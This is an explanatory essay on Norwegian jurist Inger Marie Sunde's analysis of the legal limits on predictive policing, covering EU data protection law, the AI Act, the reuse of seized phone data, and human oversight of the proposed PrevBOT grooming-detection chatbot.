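# Inger Marie Sunde on the legal limits of predictive and automated policing

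## Who Sunde is and which law she applies

Inger Marie Sunde is a Norwegian lawyer and a professor at the Norwegian Police University College. She writes about police powers, digital evidence and artificial intelligence. Some of her work deals with predictive policing, in which police use data analysis to estimate where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved in it. The term has no settled definition. *AI-based Law Enforcement Online* (Sunde, 2022) treats this as a practical problem, because the reach of a ban on "predictive policing" is unclear until the term is defined.

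In Sunde's view, the police may use a predictive tool if the law authorises the data processing, the use is targeted, and a human officer makes the decision. When two committees of the European Parliament proposed in 2022 to prohibit two kinds of prediction about individuals, she objected in an article that a blanket ban was too broad. She granted in the same article that there is much evidence of unfair practices where police rely on automated systems, but she gave discrimination only a few sentences and devoted most of the analysis to legality, privacy and human judgement.

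### From prosecutor to professor

Alongside her post at the Police University College, Sunde held a secondary professorship in "Police and Prosecution Law", a research project at the University of Bergen that ran from 2017 to 2022. She wrote the 2022 article in that role. The Norwegian Police Directorate helped fund the project, along with the Trond Mohn Foundation and the Bergen law faculty. Sunde is also one of the seven editors of the yearbook *Legal and Ethical Issues in Digital Policing* (Stol, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a 2023 conference at the Police Academy in Apeldoorn, the Netherlands. She co-wrote its chapter on police "fishing" in large data lakes.

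Before that she was a prosecutor. In 2014 the presidium of Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, proposed her for the EOS Committee, which oversees the intelligence, surveillance and security services. The committee lists her as a member from 2014 to 2019. The presidium's recommendation describes her as a former senior public prosecutor at Økokrim, the national authority for economic and environmental crime, and as a member and secretary of two successive law-reform committees on computer crime. The State Administration Database's *Datakrimutvalget* confirms her membership in 2002 and 2003, when the government wanted computer-crime provisions for a new penal code.

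In her early writing, Sunde sided with investigators. In *IKT-kriminalitet*, Sunde (2000) argued that phone and internet providers should register subscriber identities and traffic data and keep them for at least a year, because investigators of computer crime needed them. The courts later grew wary of such schemes, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive that had harmonised data retention across the EU, according to the preface to the yearbook by Stol and colleagues.

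Her doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo, *Automatisert inndragning* ("Automated confiscation"), was about using a machine to enforce a court's decision. Lavonen's review of the thesis, *Inger Marie Sunde*, explains how this would work. If the police seize a computer holding 30,000 sexual abuse images of children and a court confiscates the images, an internet filter then recognises and blocks every identical copy using checksums, which work as digital fingerprints of files. Sunde limited the idea to abuse images and malicious software. In *Automatisert rettshåndhevelse på nettet*, Sunde (2011) argued that if courts can only punish people, with prison or fines, the illegal files themselves stay out of the law's reach.

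The main legal question was whether one confiscation order could cover copies that the court had never seen. Sunde answered that a file and its copies share one data identity and so count as a single object in law. Lavonen accepted that reading but wanted the copies to come up at the trial too, and pointed to a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected a filtering order against a Belgian internet provider because it amounted to general monitoring. Sunde replied in a later article that the state also has a duty to protect the private life of the child in the picture. In the thesis, the machine carries out a decision that a judge has already made. A machine's prediction comes before anyone has decided anything, which is why Sunde writes much more about human judgement in her later work.

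### Places and persons

Sunde sorts predictive tools by what the police want to learn from them. A place-based tool estimates where crime is likely. The usual example is software that maps past burglaries to find "hot spots". A person-based tool uses data about an individual to estimate something about that same person, such as the risk that a man with two convictions for violence will offend again. She groups object-based uses, such as automatic number plate recognition, with place-based tools.

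Whether a use is person-based depends on what the police want to learn, not on the technique. A computer processes a fingerprint as an object, much like a stolen antique, but if the police analyse it to learn something about its owner, the use is person-based. Sunde uses "prediction" for any statement of probability, whether or not it concerns the future, so the word includes an estimate that someone has probably already committed a crime or is probably unreliable. The distinction between person-based and other uses is less clear in practice, because officers sent to a hot spot will stop particular people there. It still matters in law, because most of the rules below restrict estimates about people far more than other estimates.

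### The layers of law

Sunde first applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Norway as a member of the Council of Europe. Article 8 protects private life, and a public authority may interfere with that right only if doing so has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Crime prevention is one of the aims listed in the article, so the police usually meet the second condition easily. The arguments are about the other two: whether a statute covers what the police did, and whether the gain justified the intrusion.

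Sunde (2021) worked through this test at length in *Effektiv, tillitvekkende og rettssikker behandling av databevis*, a law-reform report for the Ministry of Justice that reviewed the Norwegian rules on searching for and seizing data. Parliament had written those rules with physical evidence in mind, and the Supreme Court had said more than once that data needed its own rules. Sunde treated copying a device's contents as an interference that requires statutory authority, and drafted a separate provision to give that authority. She also discussed a requirement that searches be targeted, which she returns to in her writing on AI.

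Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. The ministry had asked Sunde to assess Articles 6 and 8, and she proposed, among other things, that the defence should routinely get a copy of the data the police have secured from the accused. In the 2022 paper she writes that people who have served their sentences have the same right as anyone else to be presumed innocent and left in peace by the police. But Article 6 refers to people charged with an offence, and most predictions concern people who have not been charged, so Article 8 gives firmer protection at that stage.

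Sunde also applies the Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, which governs how police and prosecutors process personal data. The EU wrote it as a companion to the GDPR, its general data protection regulation. Personal data means any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so even a chat message under a false name may qualify. The directive requires a legal basis for every act of processing, limits reuse of the data, and restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as behaviour, reliability or movements. Sunde calls the term elastic and concludes that it covers practically every person-based prediction by the police.

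In addition, the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Sunde analysed the European Commission's 2021 draft, and the EU changed both the wording and the numbering before adopting the Act in 2024, so her article explains the scheme but not the final text. The draft had four risk levels.

| Risk level | Consequence | Police example in the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions |
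| High | Detailed duties for providers and users, human oversight | Estimating whether a person will offend or reoffend |
| Limited | Duty to be open about the use of AI | Chatbots, though the police escape the duty when fighting crime |
| Low or minimal | No duties under the Act | Predictions about places or objects |

Sunde found the word "ban" misleading in the first row, because a state could authorise live identification by law in three narrowly defined situations. She also saw that a single tool can fit several rows, and proposed to apply the strictest. A police chatbot that picks out possible offenders should therefore count as high-risk, even though chatbots as such appear further down. (Her own example is PrevBOT, a proposed police chatbot for preventing sexual abuse of children.)

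The last layer is Norwegian criminal procedure. Under section 224 of the Criminal Procedure Act, the police need reasonable ground to believe that someone has committed a crime before they open an investigation. Investigation means gathering evidence to find out whether an offence took place and who was responsible. Prosecution also requires a formal charge. Police work before reasonable ground exists counts as prevention or intelligence, and most predictive tools operate at this stage. A prediction may even help to supply the reasonable ground, which is why the threshold matters in Sunde's analysis.

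### How the EU rules reach Norway

Norway is outside the EU, and the two instruments become part of its law in different ways. The directive does so as a development of the rules of Schengen, the area of passport-free travel and police cooperation in which Norway takes part by agreement with the EU. Norway has implemented the directive mainly through the Police Databases Act, which is in force.

The European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement extends the EU's single market to Norway. An EU regulation such as the AI Act takes effect in Norway only after the EEA states have added it to that agreement and Norway has made it part of its own law. According to a government memo reproduced on europalov.no, the AI Act needs a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement, which means Norway must first complete its constitutional procedures.

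In June 2025 the government sent a draft AI law out for comment. The draft would make the EU regulation apply as Norwegian law, according to the trade association TEK Norge's *Høringssvar* (2025). Norway's national human rights institution, NIM, supported incorporation in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). The law was still not in place in early August 2026, according to a news agency report in Digi.no, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). An executive at an AI governance company, writing in Digi.no's *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), expected Norway to adopt it in 2027.

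Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act, postponing some of its requirements. The changes took effect in the EU on 27 July 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards them as more cosmetic than real and as a way for the EU to buy time. Norway opened a consultation on the amendments on 30 October, and Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, notes that the consultation does not change any existing Norwegian rules.

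The bans on unacceptable uses of AI already apply in the EU, as the Council of the EU has confirmed, but in October 2026 *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) still described a ban as coming to Norway "soon". If the Norwegian police adopted a forbidden practice today, they would not breach the AI Act, though they might well breach the Police Databases Act or Article 8.

### Why the AI Act cannot authorise a prediction

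Sunde writes early in her 2022 article that the AI Act gives the police no legal basis for processing personal data. The Act adds duties to those in the data protection rules, and the authority to process the data has to come from those rules or from other legislation. The preamble to the adopted Act takes the same position, except where the Act specifically provides otherwise.

So the question of legal basis comes before the question of compliance with the Act. A police force could document its system, test it for errors and put an officer in charge of it, as the high-risk rules require, and still act unlawfully because no statute lets it analyse the data. Place-based prediction carries no duties under the Act, but the police still need a legal basis if the tool uses personal data to identify risky places.

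In Norway they would look first to the Police Databases Act. Lovdata's *The Police Databases Act* (2010), an unofficial English translation, shows how narrow the opening is. Outside an individual criminal case, section 5 lets the police process personal data to combat crime only if the person belongs to one of a few groups:

- people associated with a group that largely lives by crime, or whom the police may assume "on the basis of other objective grounds" to commit offences
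- people with a special connection to them
- victims and likely victims
- informants.

Section 7 also requires that biometric data used to identify someone be strictly necessary for the purpose. A tool that gave every resident of a town a risk score would be very hard to fit under section 5, whatever its risk category under the AI Act. The exception is a four-month window in which the police may check whether data qualify.

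### A regulation where the police were used to a directive

Sunde also sees the form of the AI Act as a break with the EU's earlier approach. The EU regulated police data through a directive, which sets goals and leaves each member state to write its own rules to reach them. It chose that form because of what the directive's preamble calls the "special nature" of the field. The AI Act is a regulation, so its detailed rules bind the police in every member state without national legislatures having to write their own.

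This makes her critical of loose drafting. The 2021 draft used "profiling" in some of its police provisions and "assessment" in others, and she concludes that the two terms mean the same thing. She also finds no real difference between profiling a person to predict a crime and assessing the risk that the person will commit one. A national legislature could clarify the wording when implementing a directive, but under a regulation officers and courts have to apply the text as written. She suggests that the EU might deal with the police in a separate instrument, as it did when it adopted the police directive alongside the GDPR.

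In their preface to the yearbook by Stol and colleagues, however, Lentz and Naarttijärvi call a regulation a particularly strong tool because it cannot vary from state to state. That can benefit citizens, since no government can weaken the protection when it writes the national rules. Sunde also draws the contrast too sharply, because the draft AI Act let each state decide whether to allow live biometric identification. Norway will implement the AI Act through its own statute, but if that statute simply makes the EU text apply as Norwegian law, as the 2025 draft proposed, the Norwegian legislature will have little more room to fix the wording than the member states have.

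## Which data the police may analyse again

When the police investigate a fraud, they often copy the suspect's whole phone, because they cannot separate the useful messages from the rest until they have looked. Most of the copy never becomes evidence. Sunde, Christensen and Lentz (2025), in *'Fishing' in large data lakes*, cite an Icelandic case in which investigators secured 20 million emails and used 6,300 of them, about 0.03 per cent. The police may still hold the unused data for years. They could search it for evidence of other crimes, pass it to colleagues on another case, or combine it with other copies to look for patterns. Predictive tools need large amounts of data about people, and old case files, such as the chat logs that might train PrevBOT, are an obvious source.

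Two principles in the Law Enforcement Directive restrict the reuse of data. Purpose limitation means that the police must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not process it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation means that the data must not be excessive for the purpose. Te Molder and colleagues, in *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing*, see an inherent tension here, because police forces adopt data-driven methods largely to combine and reuse data. They add that the conditions for applying purpose limitation in criminal investigations are not clearly defined.

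### Only what the police have seen

In *To have or have not* (2023), Sunde proposes that the police may reuse only assessed data, meaning data whose content they saw while analysing it for the original case. They should delete the rest (excess data) or make it inaccessible once that case is final.

Suppose the fraud investigators read the suspect's messages to his bank and also a quarrel with his brother that turns out to be irrelevant. Both are assessed data, because the rule depends on what the police know, not on what proved useful. The 30,000 photos that nobody opened are excess data. The 2025 chapter sometimes describes excess data as data that were not relevant to the case, which would include the quarrel. But Sunde, Christensen and Lentz accept that an examiner inevitably learns more than the case needs, and they would let the police reuse that knowledge if the directive's other conditions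 are met.

Sunde relies mainly on the case law on Article 8, where she finds the principle that an investigation must keep to its purpose. That purpose is to clear up a particular suspicion, so ideally the police would take only the data that bear on it. They take more because they have no practical way of filtering a phone when they seize it. In her view, this difficulty does not entitle them to the surplus data. She also appeals to fairness, and it does seem unfair that a phone's owner loses privacy only because the police could not sort the contents sooner.

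Sunde's last argument is that her rule would be consistent with the rules on intercepted communications. Norwegian police may use intercepted material to advance any investigation. To use it as evidence of a different offence, they must normally show that the offence could itself have justified interception, which requires a statutory penalty level of at least ten years. They may not use it for general intelligence work, except to avert a crime, and they must delete or block it when the case is final. Norwegian law has no matching provision for data on a seized phone. Without Sunde's rule, the police would have more freedom to use data copied from a phone than communications intercepted from it, even though the copy may hold years of messages.

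The interception rules support limits on reuse, but they do not support Sunde's distinction between assessed data and excess data, because Norwegian law treats everything the police intercept as known to them, whether or not an officer has listened to it.

That line also gives the police an awkward incentive to open more files, since they may then keep more data. It is unclear how the line applies when software examines the files. If a program sorts all 30,000 photos and shows an officer fifty, probably only those fifty count as assessed, because Sunde, Christensen and Lentz define assessed data as data that "came to the examiner's knowledge". This reading would keep most machine-processed data out of later analysis, though the police would no doubt argue that they had analysed the whole phone.

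### What EU law requires before reuse

Article 4(2) of the directive lets the police process data for a new law-enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. When a ministry reused data from an internal investigation for staff management, the EU's Court of Justice applied the GDPR instead of the directive, according to the legal publisher Lexxion.

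Sunde builds her rule on the word "collected" in Article 4. If the police have "collected" only the data they have seen, the article does not let them reuse the rest. This reading is strained, because in ordinary language the police collect a file when they copy it. It could even backfire, because the duty in Article 4(1) to collect data for a specified purpose uses the same word and, read narrowly, might not protect the unopened files.

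The court has not ruled on this point. In *Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (2022), Bulgarian authorities gathered data about a man they regarded as a victim, and prosecutors then used it to prosecute him. The court held that investigation and prosecution are separate purposes, so the change of purpose had to satisfy Article 4(2). It accepted that investigators must gather any potentially relevant data before they know the facts, and that reuse may concern a different offence. But Sunde, Christensen and Lentz point out that the police already knew the content of all the data in that case. The court therefore had no reason to discuss unopened files.

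The three authors derive a further condition from rulings on data retention, a practice Sunde had favoured in 2000. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that the authorities may not use data retained for national security to prosecute an ordinary offence, although they may use data retained against serious crime to protect national security. It confirmed this in *G.D.*, reasoning that the ban on general retention for fighting serious crime would otherwise have no effect. Sunde, Christensen and Lentz infer that the police may reuse excess data only for an offence at least as serious as the original one. They compare excess data with retained data because nobody knows, when either is stored, whether it will be needed.

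The analogy is reasonable but loose, because the court ranked broad objectives, placing national security above serious crime, and did not compare individual offences. Deciding whether a large fraud is more serious than a small drug deal requires a measure of seriousness, which the ranking does not provide.

### One phone, three further uses

In a routine search, the investigator working on the fraud also sets the forensic software to look for child sexual abuse material, though nothing points to any. The software could use the checksum matching discussed in Sunde's doctoral thesis, although the images there had already been ruled on by a court. The directive does not require suspicion, but because the search concerns a different crime, it counts as a new purpose. A statute must therefore authorise it, and it must be proportionate. The new offence must also be at least as serious as the fraud,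 which child abuse offences usually would be. EU law therefore seems to let a national legislature authorise routine searches of this kind, a permissive result given that the authors warn against fishing expeditions.

Detectives on a drug case might learn that their suspect knows the owner of the phone and ask for the full copy. This situation fits Article 4(2) most directly, and the same conditions apply. Sunde, Christensen and Lentz are unsure how far *Inspektor* supports this reuse, because they read the court as allowing reuse for another purpose, "namely" a better understanding of crime. The English text of the judgment uses "in particular" instead, which makes that aim one example of a permitted purpose. The ruling probably helps the detectives more than the chapter suggests, at least with data that the first team has already read.

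Pooling for intelligence comes closest to predictive policing. The police store the copy with data from other cases and search across them for unknown patterns and social relations, which could give them reasonable ground to open new investigations. The chapter appears to contradict itself on whether the law permits this. Sunde, Christensen and Lentz call the law "unclear and contentious" in their discussion of proportionality and cite scholars who think such use would make data protection almost illusory, but in their summary of EU law they write that recital 27 of the directive's preamble permits the police to detect patterns.

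A passage on deletion partly reconciles the two. They conclude there that the police may register and store assessed data but must anonymise excess data, so excess data serve mainly to reveal crime patterns. On that reading, the police could learn from a thousand seized phones that fraudsters tend to recruit helpers through a certain app, but not that a particular man was one of the helpers.

Some difficulties remain:

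- Recital 27 is about personal data, and about links between offences that the police have already detected. Data that are truly anonymous fall outside the directive and need no permission from it.
- Removing the names is itself an operation on personal data, so the police need a legal basis for that step as well.
- Anonymous data are of little use for finding social relations, which are part of what the police want from the pool.

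It is also doubtful whether the contents of a phone can be anonymised. De Hert and Sajfert (2021), in *The Fundamental Right to Personal Data Protection in Criminal Investigations and Proceedings*, quote Broeders and colleagues, who warn that it is now relatively easy to "construct" a person from a few data points that do not refer to anyone directly. Anonymisation may allow general studies of crime, and perhaps place-based prediction, but it does not allow person-based prediction from excess data, because such prediction by definition has to single somebody out.

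### Is the seriousness test looser than Sunde's own rule?

Under the 2023 rule, the police may not use excess data later, however serious the new crime is. Under the seriousness test, other investigators may search the data if the new offence is serious enough and the original case is still pending, and a case can stay pending for years.

The test also has the odd effect of giving the least protection to people suspected of the least serious offences. The less serious the original offence, the more offences qualify for a later search, so investigators of almost any crime could search a phone that the police seized over a petty theft. One defence is that a judge who allowed the seizure for a minor offence would also have allowed it for a serious one, but the judge authorised a search for evidence of the theft, not a general store of material about the owner.

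Sunde, Christensen and Lentz still call the narrow reading of "collected" reasonable, though they treat it as an open question, and they do not present the seriousness test as a replacement for Sunde's rule. The test is probably best read as the minimum that follows from existing rulings, and the 2023 rule as the interpretation they would like courts to adopt. Yet they also write, with little hedging, that excess data are available for other sufficiently serious cases until the original case ends. A prosecutor could cite that sentence against Sunde's earlier article.

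They see the Norwegian interception rule as consistent with the seriousness test, but it applies a different criterion. If the police tapped a phone over an offence with a maximum sentence of 21 years, they could use the recording as evidence of an offence with a maximum of ten, because that offence could also have justified interception, whereas the seriousness test would not allow this.

The chapter relies partly on De Hert and Sajfert for a stricter view of intelligence use. They do argue that the directive forbids the police to collect and process data "just in case" on the scale of mass surveillance, but their paper is otherwise more permissive than the chapter implies. They stress that the GDPR limits data to what is necessary, whereas the directive bars only excessive data, so the police can "hold on to data in a rougher manner". They conclude that the directive allows big data policing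 if the law provides for it and the reuse is compatible, necessary and proportionate. Keeping thousands of unopened phone copies for some future analysis looks like "just in case" storage, but a legislature could try to avoid that objection by writing a more definite purpose into the statute. Their paper leaves more room for this than Sunde would want.

### Denmark and Norway

Denmark, like Norway, has implemented the directive, yet the chapter shows how differently the two countries would treat the same phone.

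| Further use of the fraud phone | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Routine search for abuse material | No clear limit in criminal procedure | Unlawful without a concrete suspicion |
| Search in another investigation | Possible, though a lesser offence restricts use as evidence | Possible if the new case meets the conditions for a search; the status of excess data is disputed |
| Pooling for intelligence | Few effective limits | Sharing possible, bulk storage excluded |

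Norway is stricter mainly because its Supreme Court regards the analysis of copied data as a continuation of the search that secured them. Each analysis therefore needs probable cause, which Sunde, Christensen and Lentz put at a likelihood of at least 50 per cent, and it must keep to the suspicion that justified the search. An examiner may not look for signs of other crimes, but if the examiner finds some by chance, the prosecutor can widen the investigation.

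Sunde finds less support in data protection law. Section 4 of the Police Databases Act allows the police to process data for the purpose of collection and for "other police purposes", which on its face covers nearly everything they do. Her answer relies on the section's Norwegian word for data, *opplysninger*, which literally refers to something that sheds light and so suggests that someone has learnt it. No court has considered the argument, the preparatory works do not mention the problem, and Sunde was the only scholar who had written about it before the chapter. The duty to delete data that is no longer needed for the case supports her more firmly. Norwegian law thus allows the police to share seized data but also requires them to delete much of it, and the three authors want the legislature to resolve this conflict. For intelligence use, section 5 requires the police to assess the need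 for each piece of information, so they cannot simply store everything on a phone.

The Danish legislature copied the directive's wording closely and left the details to other statutes, which provide few. The Danish procedural code sets no deadline for deleting data copied from a phone and does not require suspicion before the police search the copy. If the police find material about a new offence that could not have justified the original measure, the code restricts its use as evidence, but they may still use it to find other evidence. The drafters had accidental discoveries in mind, such as stolen goods found during a search for drugs. Sunde, Christensen and Lentz object that a deliberate search for other crimes is not accidental, though they concede that the wording probably permits it.

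Storage times are also long. The Danish criminal register may keep information until two years after a person's death. In a Bulgarian case, the EU court held that a state may not keep everyone's data until death without regard to the circumstances. The three authors think the Danish rule most likely fails that standard, and they expected more rulings of this kind.

The next judgment went at least partly the other way. *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*, from MediaLaws, describes a ruling of 20 November 2025 about a former Czech deputy minister convicted over a subsidy and the law under which the police collect and store suspects' biometric and genetic data. According to the headline of eucrim's *ECJ*, the police may collect such data indiscriminately and store it without limit. The police collect this data to identify people later, so the ruling does not decide what should happen to unopened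 files on a phone. But it gives less reason to expect that the court will push states towards early deletion.

Denmark already has a system for analysis across cases. In *POL-INTEL*, Christensen (2024) describes a platform that the Danish police began introducing in 2017, after the 2015 terrorist attack in Copenhagen. About 11,000 police employees can search it for a person, an address or a vehicle, and about 800 can run fuller analyses with maps, timelines and network diagrams. A court fined one employee who had looked up a car's number plate without an official reason. The employee had used the plate to find the owner, her mother, her daughter, her former husband and a man she had been involved with 12 or 13 years before.

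Christensen uses Sunde's 2023 article to argue that the police cannot lawfully process data in POL-INTEL if they should have deleted the data, because holding the data is already unlawful. The Danish police have told parliament that several of their systems have problems with deletion.

Germany's Constitutional Court took a stricter line in February 2023, when it struck down legislation on automated police data analysis as disproportionate. The court accepted that such systems can be valuable, but it required a concrete suspicion of a serious offence, among other conditions, and excluded some data, including telephone traffic data. When members of the Danish parliament asked whether the judgment gave reason to reconsider POL-INTEL, the justice minister said it did not. According to Christensen, the Norwegian police have bought a system from the same supplier, and critics there have questioned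 whether it complies with data protection law.

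## What a machine's prediction counts for in law

Even when the police may lawfully analyse someone's data, they must still decide what the result entitles them to do. Sunde examines this question using PrevBOT, the chatbot she designed on paper with Nina Sunde, a police superintendent and doctoral student at the Police University College. They describe the technology in the first of two articles, *Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (Sunde and Sunde, 2021).

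The tool is meant for open chat rooms, where adults who want to abuse children often make first contact, many under a false age or gender. One offender can reach many victims this way. In 2019 a Norwegian court sentenced a 27-year-old man for abusing 270 children over two and a half years. An officer in such a room sees only user names and text, and cannot tell whether "Lisa 12" is a twelve-year-old girl or a grown man.

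### From chat room to warning

PrevBOT would work in this order:

1. An officer picks the chat rooms. PrevBOT joins at the level of an ordinary user and either just reads or also chats, for example as a 13-year-old girl.
2. The software checks whether the room contains sexualised speech and whether both children and adults are present. If so, it flags the room as a "Problematic Space".
3. Within that room, it compares the participants' writing with chats by convicted offenders, which the police hold in a database. Sunde and Sunde call a recognisable writing style a "linguistic fingerprint".
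4. If it finds no match, it looks among the sexualised conversations for adults who are talking to children or who have given a false gender.
5. It alerts the officer, who decides what to do.

The officer may send the recipient a warning that he has been chatting with the police and that contacting a child for sexual purposes is illegal. The message may also state that the police have logged the chat and the IP address, refer him to treatment programmes, and include a link for complaints in case the software has picked out an innocent person. If his writing matches that of a convicted offender, the officer may consider a criminal investigation.

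"Sexualised speech" is a looser category than the crime of grooming, which concerns attempts to meet a child for sexual purposes. Everything PrevBOT flags could therefore be sexualised speech without any of it being a crime.

### Why the estimate is not yet a suspicion

PrevBOT produces only probabilities, and they are about the wrong thing if the police want to know who is dangerous. That "Lisa 12" is probably a man of forty says nothing in itself about the risk that he will abuse a child. In her 2022 article, Sunde holds that the estimate becomes relevant to risk only in combination with other information. At a minimum, the room must be a risky one and the man must have taken the initiative to contact children there. (PrevBOT's invented girl counts as a child for this purpose.)

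She applies the same reasoning to people whom the software recognises. People who have served their sentences are again presumed innocent, so the police must establish that the room is risky before they use the identification function, and a match matters only in that setting. They could not use the software to search the internet for the places convicted people visit.

The 2021 design fits this principle only loosely. Once the software has flagged a room, it looks for known offenders before it checks who is talking to children. It could therefore identify a man with an old conviction who was discussing football there. The 2022 article seems to require more, because it counts contact with children as part of the necessary context. Yet Sunde also writes there that recognising a convicted offender in a risky room may give the police reasonable ground to open an investigation. Much of the suspicion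 would then rest on the old conviction, which is hard to reconcile with a right to be left in peace. Her position is easier to defend if she means a match together with an approach to a child. The 2021 article at least treats a match as an investigative lead and not as evidence of identity.

A later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Helme v. Estonia* (2025), gives some support to the idea of starting with the place. It concerned a man who had written sexual messages to an undercover officer. The Estonian police had received information that people were using certain websites for sexual chats with children under 14. A prosecutor authorised an officer to join one of them, and the officer spent two months there as "Marleen12". The police had not suspected the man beforehand. He started conversations with "her" on twelve days and repeatedly turned them to sex.

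The court found no entrapment. According to its registry's summary, the lack of suspicion against him personally was not decisive, because the police had an objective suspicion "specific to a defined and limited virtual space" and the officer had stayed passive. The judgment became final in February 2026.

So the police may sometimes begin with a suspicious place and find the suspect there. But in the Estonian case, the suspicion came from information about what people had been doing on the site, and a human officer talked with the suspect. PrevBOT would itself generate the suspicion about the room. The court also ruled only on entrapment, having declared the rest of the application inadmissible, so it did not decide whether software may read everyone's messages to find a suspicious room.

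### How often the alarms would be right

The accuracy figures that Sunde and Sunde collected in 2021 are now mostly of historical interest. They predate today's large language models, and several come from unrealistic material.

| Task | Best result | Material or method |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of the writer (2017) | 68% in Arabic to 86% in Portuguese | Twitter posts |
| Gender of the writer (2019) | 72% | Skype chats, with typing rhythm |
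| Adult posing as a child (2015) | 100% | Very small data set, all the adults were police officers |
| Author of a short text (2019) | 76% | Vocabulary combined with letter pairs |
| Predatory conversation (2019) | 98% | Various classification methods |
| Grooming conversation in Norwegian (2019) | 89% | Real chats seized in criminal investigations |

The perfect score means little, because the officers may have overdone the slang and misspellings. Much of the other research on grooming used chat logs from Perverted-Justice, an American organisation whose helpers posed as children, so the conversations involved no real children. Sunde and Sunde concluded that PrevBOT would have to train on real chats from criminal cases, in the language of the country using it. The Norwegian result of 89 per cent is probably the closest of these to PrevBOT's task.

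Later research has tried to take in more of a message's context. *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis* (Street, Ihianle and colleagues, 2025) combines analysis of context with analysis of individual messages. *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), an ethics guide from the EU's police agency, Europol, uses "PrevBot" as a model case. It reports high accuracy for detecting content and for sorting people by age and gender, but more uncertain results for linguistic fingerprints. It is also not known whether a person's linguistic fingerprint stays the same over time.

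Even a highly accurate model can raise false alarms when what it looks for is rare. *Online Grooming Detection on Social Media Platforms* reports that predatory chat logs are far less common than other conversations, which also makes detection models hard to train. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PrevBOT scans 10,000 conversations, of which 20 are predatory. Suppose also that it catches 98 per cent of the predatory conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 98 per cent of the harmless ones (its specificity).

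- True alarms: 98 per cent of 20, or about 20.
- False alarms: 2 per cent of 9,980, or about 200.

Only about one alarm in eleven would be right. Suppose the police first narrow the search to a few risky rooms with 500 conversations, including the same 20. PrevBOT again catches nearly all of the 20 but raises only about ten false alarms, so two alarms in three are right. With the same software, a larger share of the alarms is right because the police knew better where to look. This is a practical reason for Sunde's rule that the police identify the risky place first.

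However, the gain depends on finding the right rooms, and in the PrevBOT design the software also estimates whether children and adults are present. If it tends to misclassify teenagers as adults, it may get both the room and the person wrong for the same reason, so the second estimate adds less than it appears to. Information from outside the software, like the reports the Estonian police received, would be a better check. One option in Europol's model case is to leave out the linguistic fingerprints and calibrate the tool to target only people over 30, which should reduce the risk to teenagers.

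### What the officer has to add

Sunde's main safeguard against these errors is an officer's judgement, which she bases legally on Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A police warning may well affect the recipient significantly, and opening an investigation can turn someone into a suspect. Sunde concludes that PrevBOT's output may only support an officer's decision. The officer must also consider other information, so approving an alert with a click would not be enough.

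Article 11 does, however, let a state authorise automated decisions by law if the law contains safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Sunde does not discuss this exception in her 2022 analysis. Under the article's wording, a legislature could perhaps let PrevBOT send warnings by itself and have an officer step in when a recipient objects. Sunde takes the stricter view that a human must decide first. She supports this with the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which she sees as protecting human dignity.

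Sunde found one of those rules, Article 14(5) of the draft Act, too weak. It required two people to verify and confirm a biometric match before anyone acted on it, but it did not require them to be experts, so two laypeople could confirm a match that neither understood. Sunde thought the reviewers should know the field, partly because there is little evidence that traits experts believe to be unique really are. In her analysis, a linguistic fingerprint is biometric data because it comes from a person's behaviour and may identify them. If two people happen to write alike, a correctly computed match could still identify the wrong person.

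The adopted Act only partly meets her objection. Article 14(5) now requires the two people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", but it also lifts the two-person requirement for law enforcement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police could therefore have only one person review the kind of match that worried her.

An officer may also find it hard to contradict the machine. Sunde cites the concern in a European Parliament report that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. The problem is greater with PrevBOT, because the officer has little basis for checking its estimates. Anyone can tell from reading a chat that it is sexual, but Sunde and Sunde justify the tool partly on the ground that humans cannot reliably detect signs of age, gender and writing style without it.

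A more transparent method might help, and the Police University College wants to build PrevBOT on a Tsetlin machine, a type of machine learning whose conclusions are easier to explain than those of a neural network. In Europol's model case, though, the Tsetlin machine handles only sexualised speech and the mood of the text. Neural networks estimate age and gender and compute the fingerprints, and nobody can explain how they reached a particular result. If PrevBOT were built this way, officers would get explanations mainly for what they could judge by reading the text.

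The officer can still reject the conclusion that the alert suggests. Even if the man is probably forty, he may have written nothing that justifies a warning. This check is worthwhile and fits Sunde's insistence on context, but it takes time. One advantage claimed for PrevBot is that each officer could monitor more chat rooms, and Europol's guide lists as unknown whether the tool would be fast enough for the operator to intervene during a chat. An officer who receives ten false alarms for every true one may also stop reading the alerts carefully.

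If an officer makes the decision, the officer and the police force must answer for it, and neither can blame the software. Sunde says little about how to hold them to account. The 2021 article proposes a complaint service within the police, so the police would at first review their own mistakes. Europol's guide adds that the police must log every use of the tool, know who operated it and train the staff. For a court to judge whether the officer really made the decision, the log would also need to show the officer's reasons.

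### Could the police lawfully use PrevBOT?

In their second article, Sunde and Sunde (2022) analyse privacy, police provocation, self-incrimination and data protection, and compare PrevBOT's functions with the draft AI Act. They conclude that the police may lawfully implement the concept. *Helme* now offers some guidance on provocation. A chatbot like the one in Europol's model case, which gives short replies and never contacts anyone first, would behave much like the Estonian officer. A chatbot that tried to keep a conversation going would be harder to defend.

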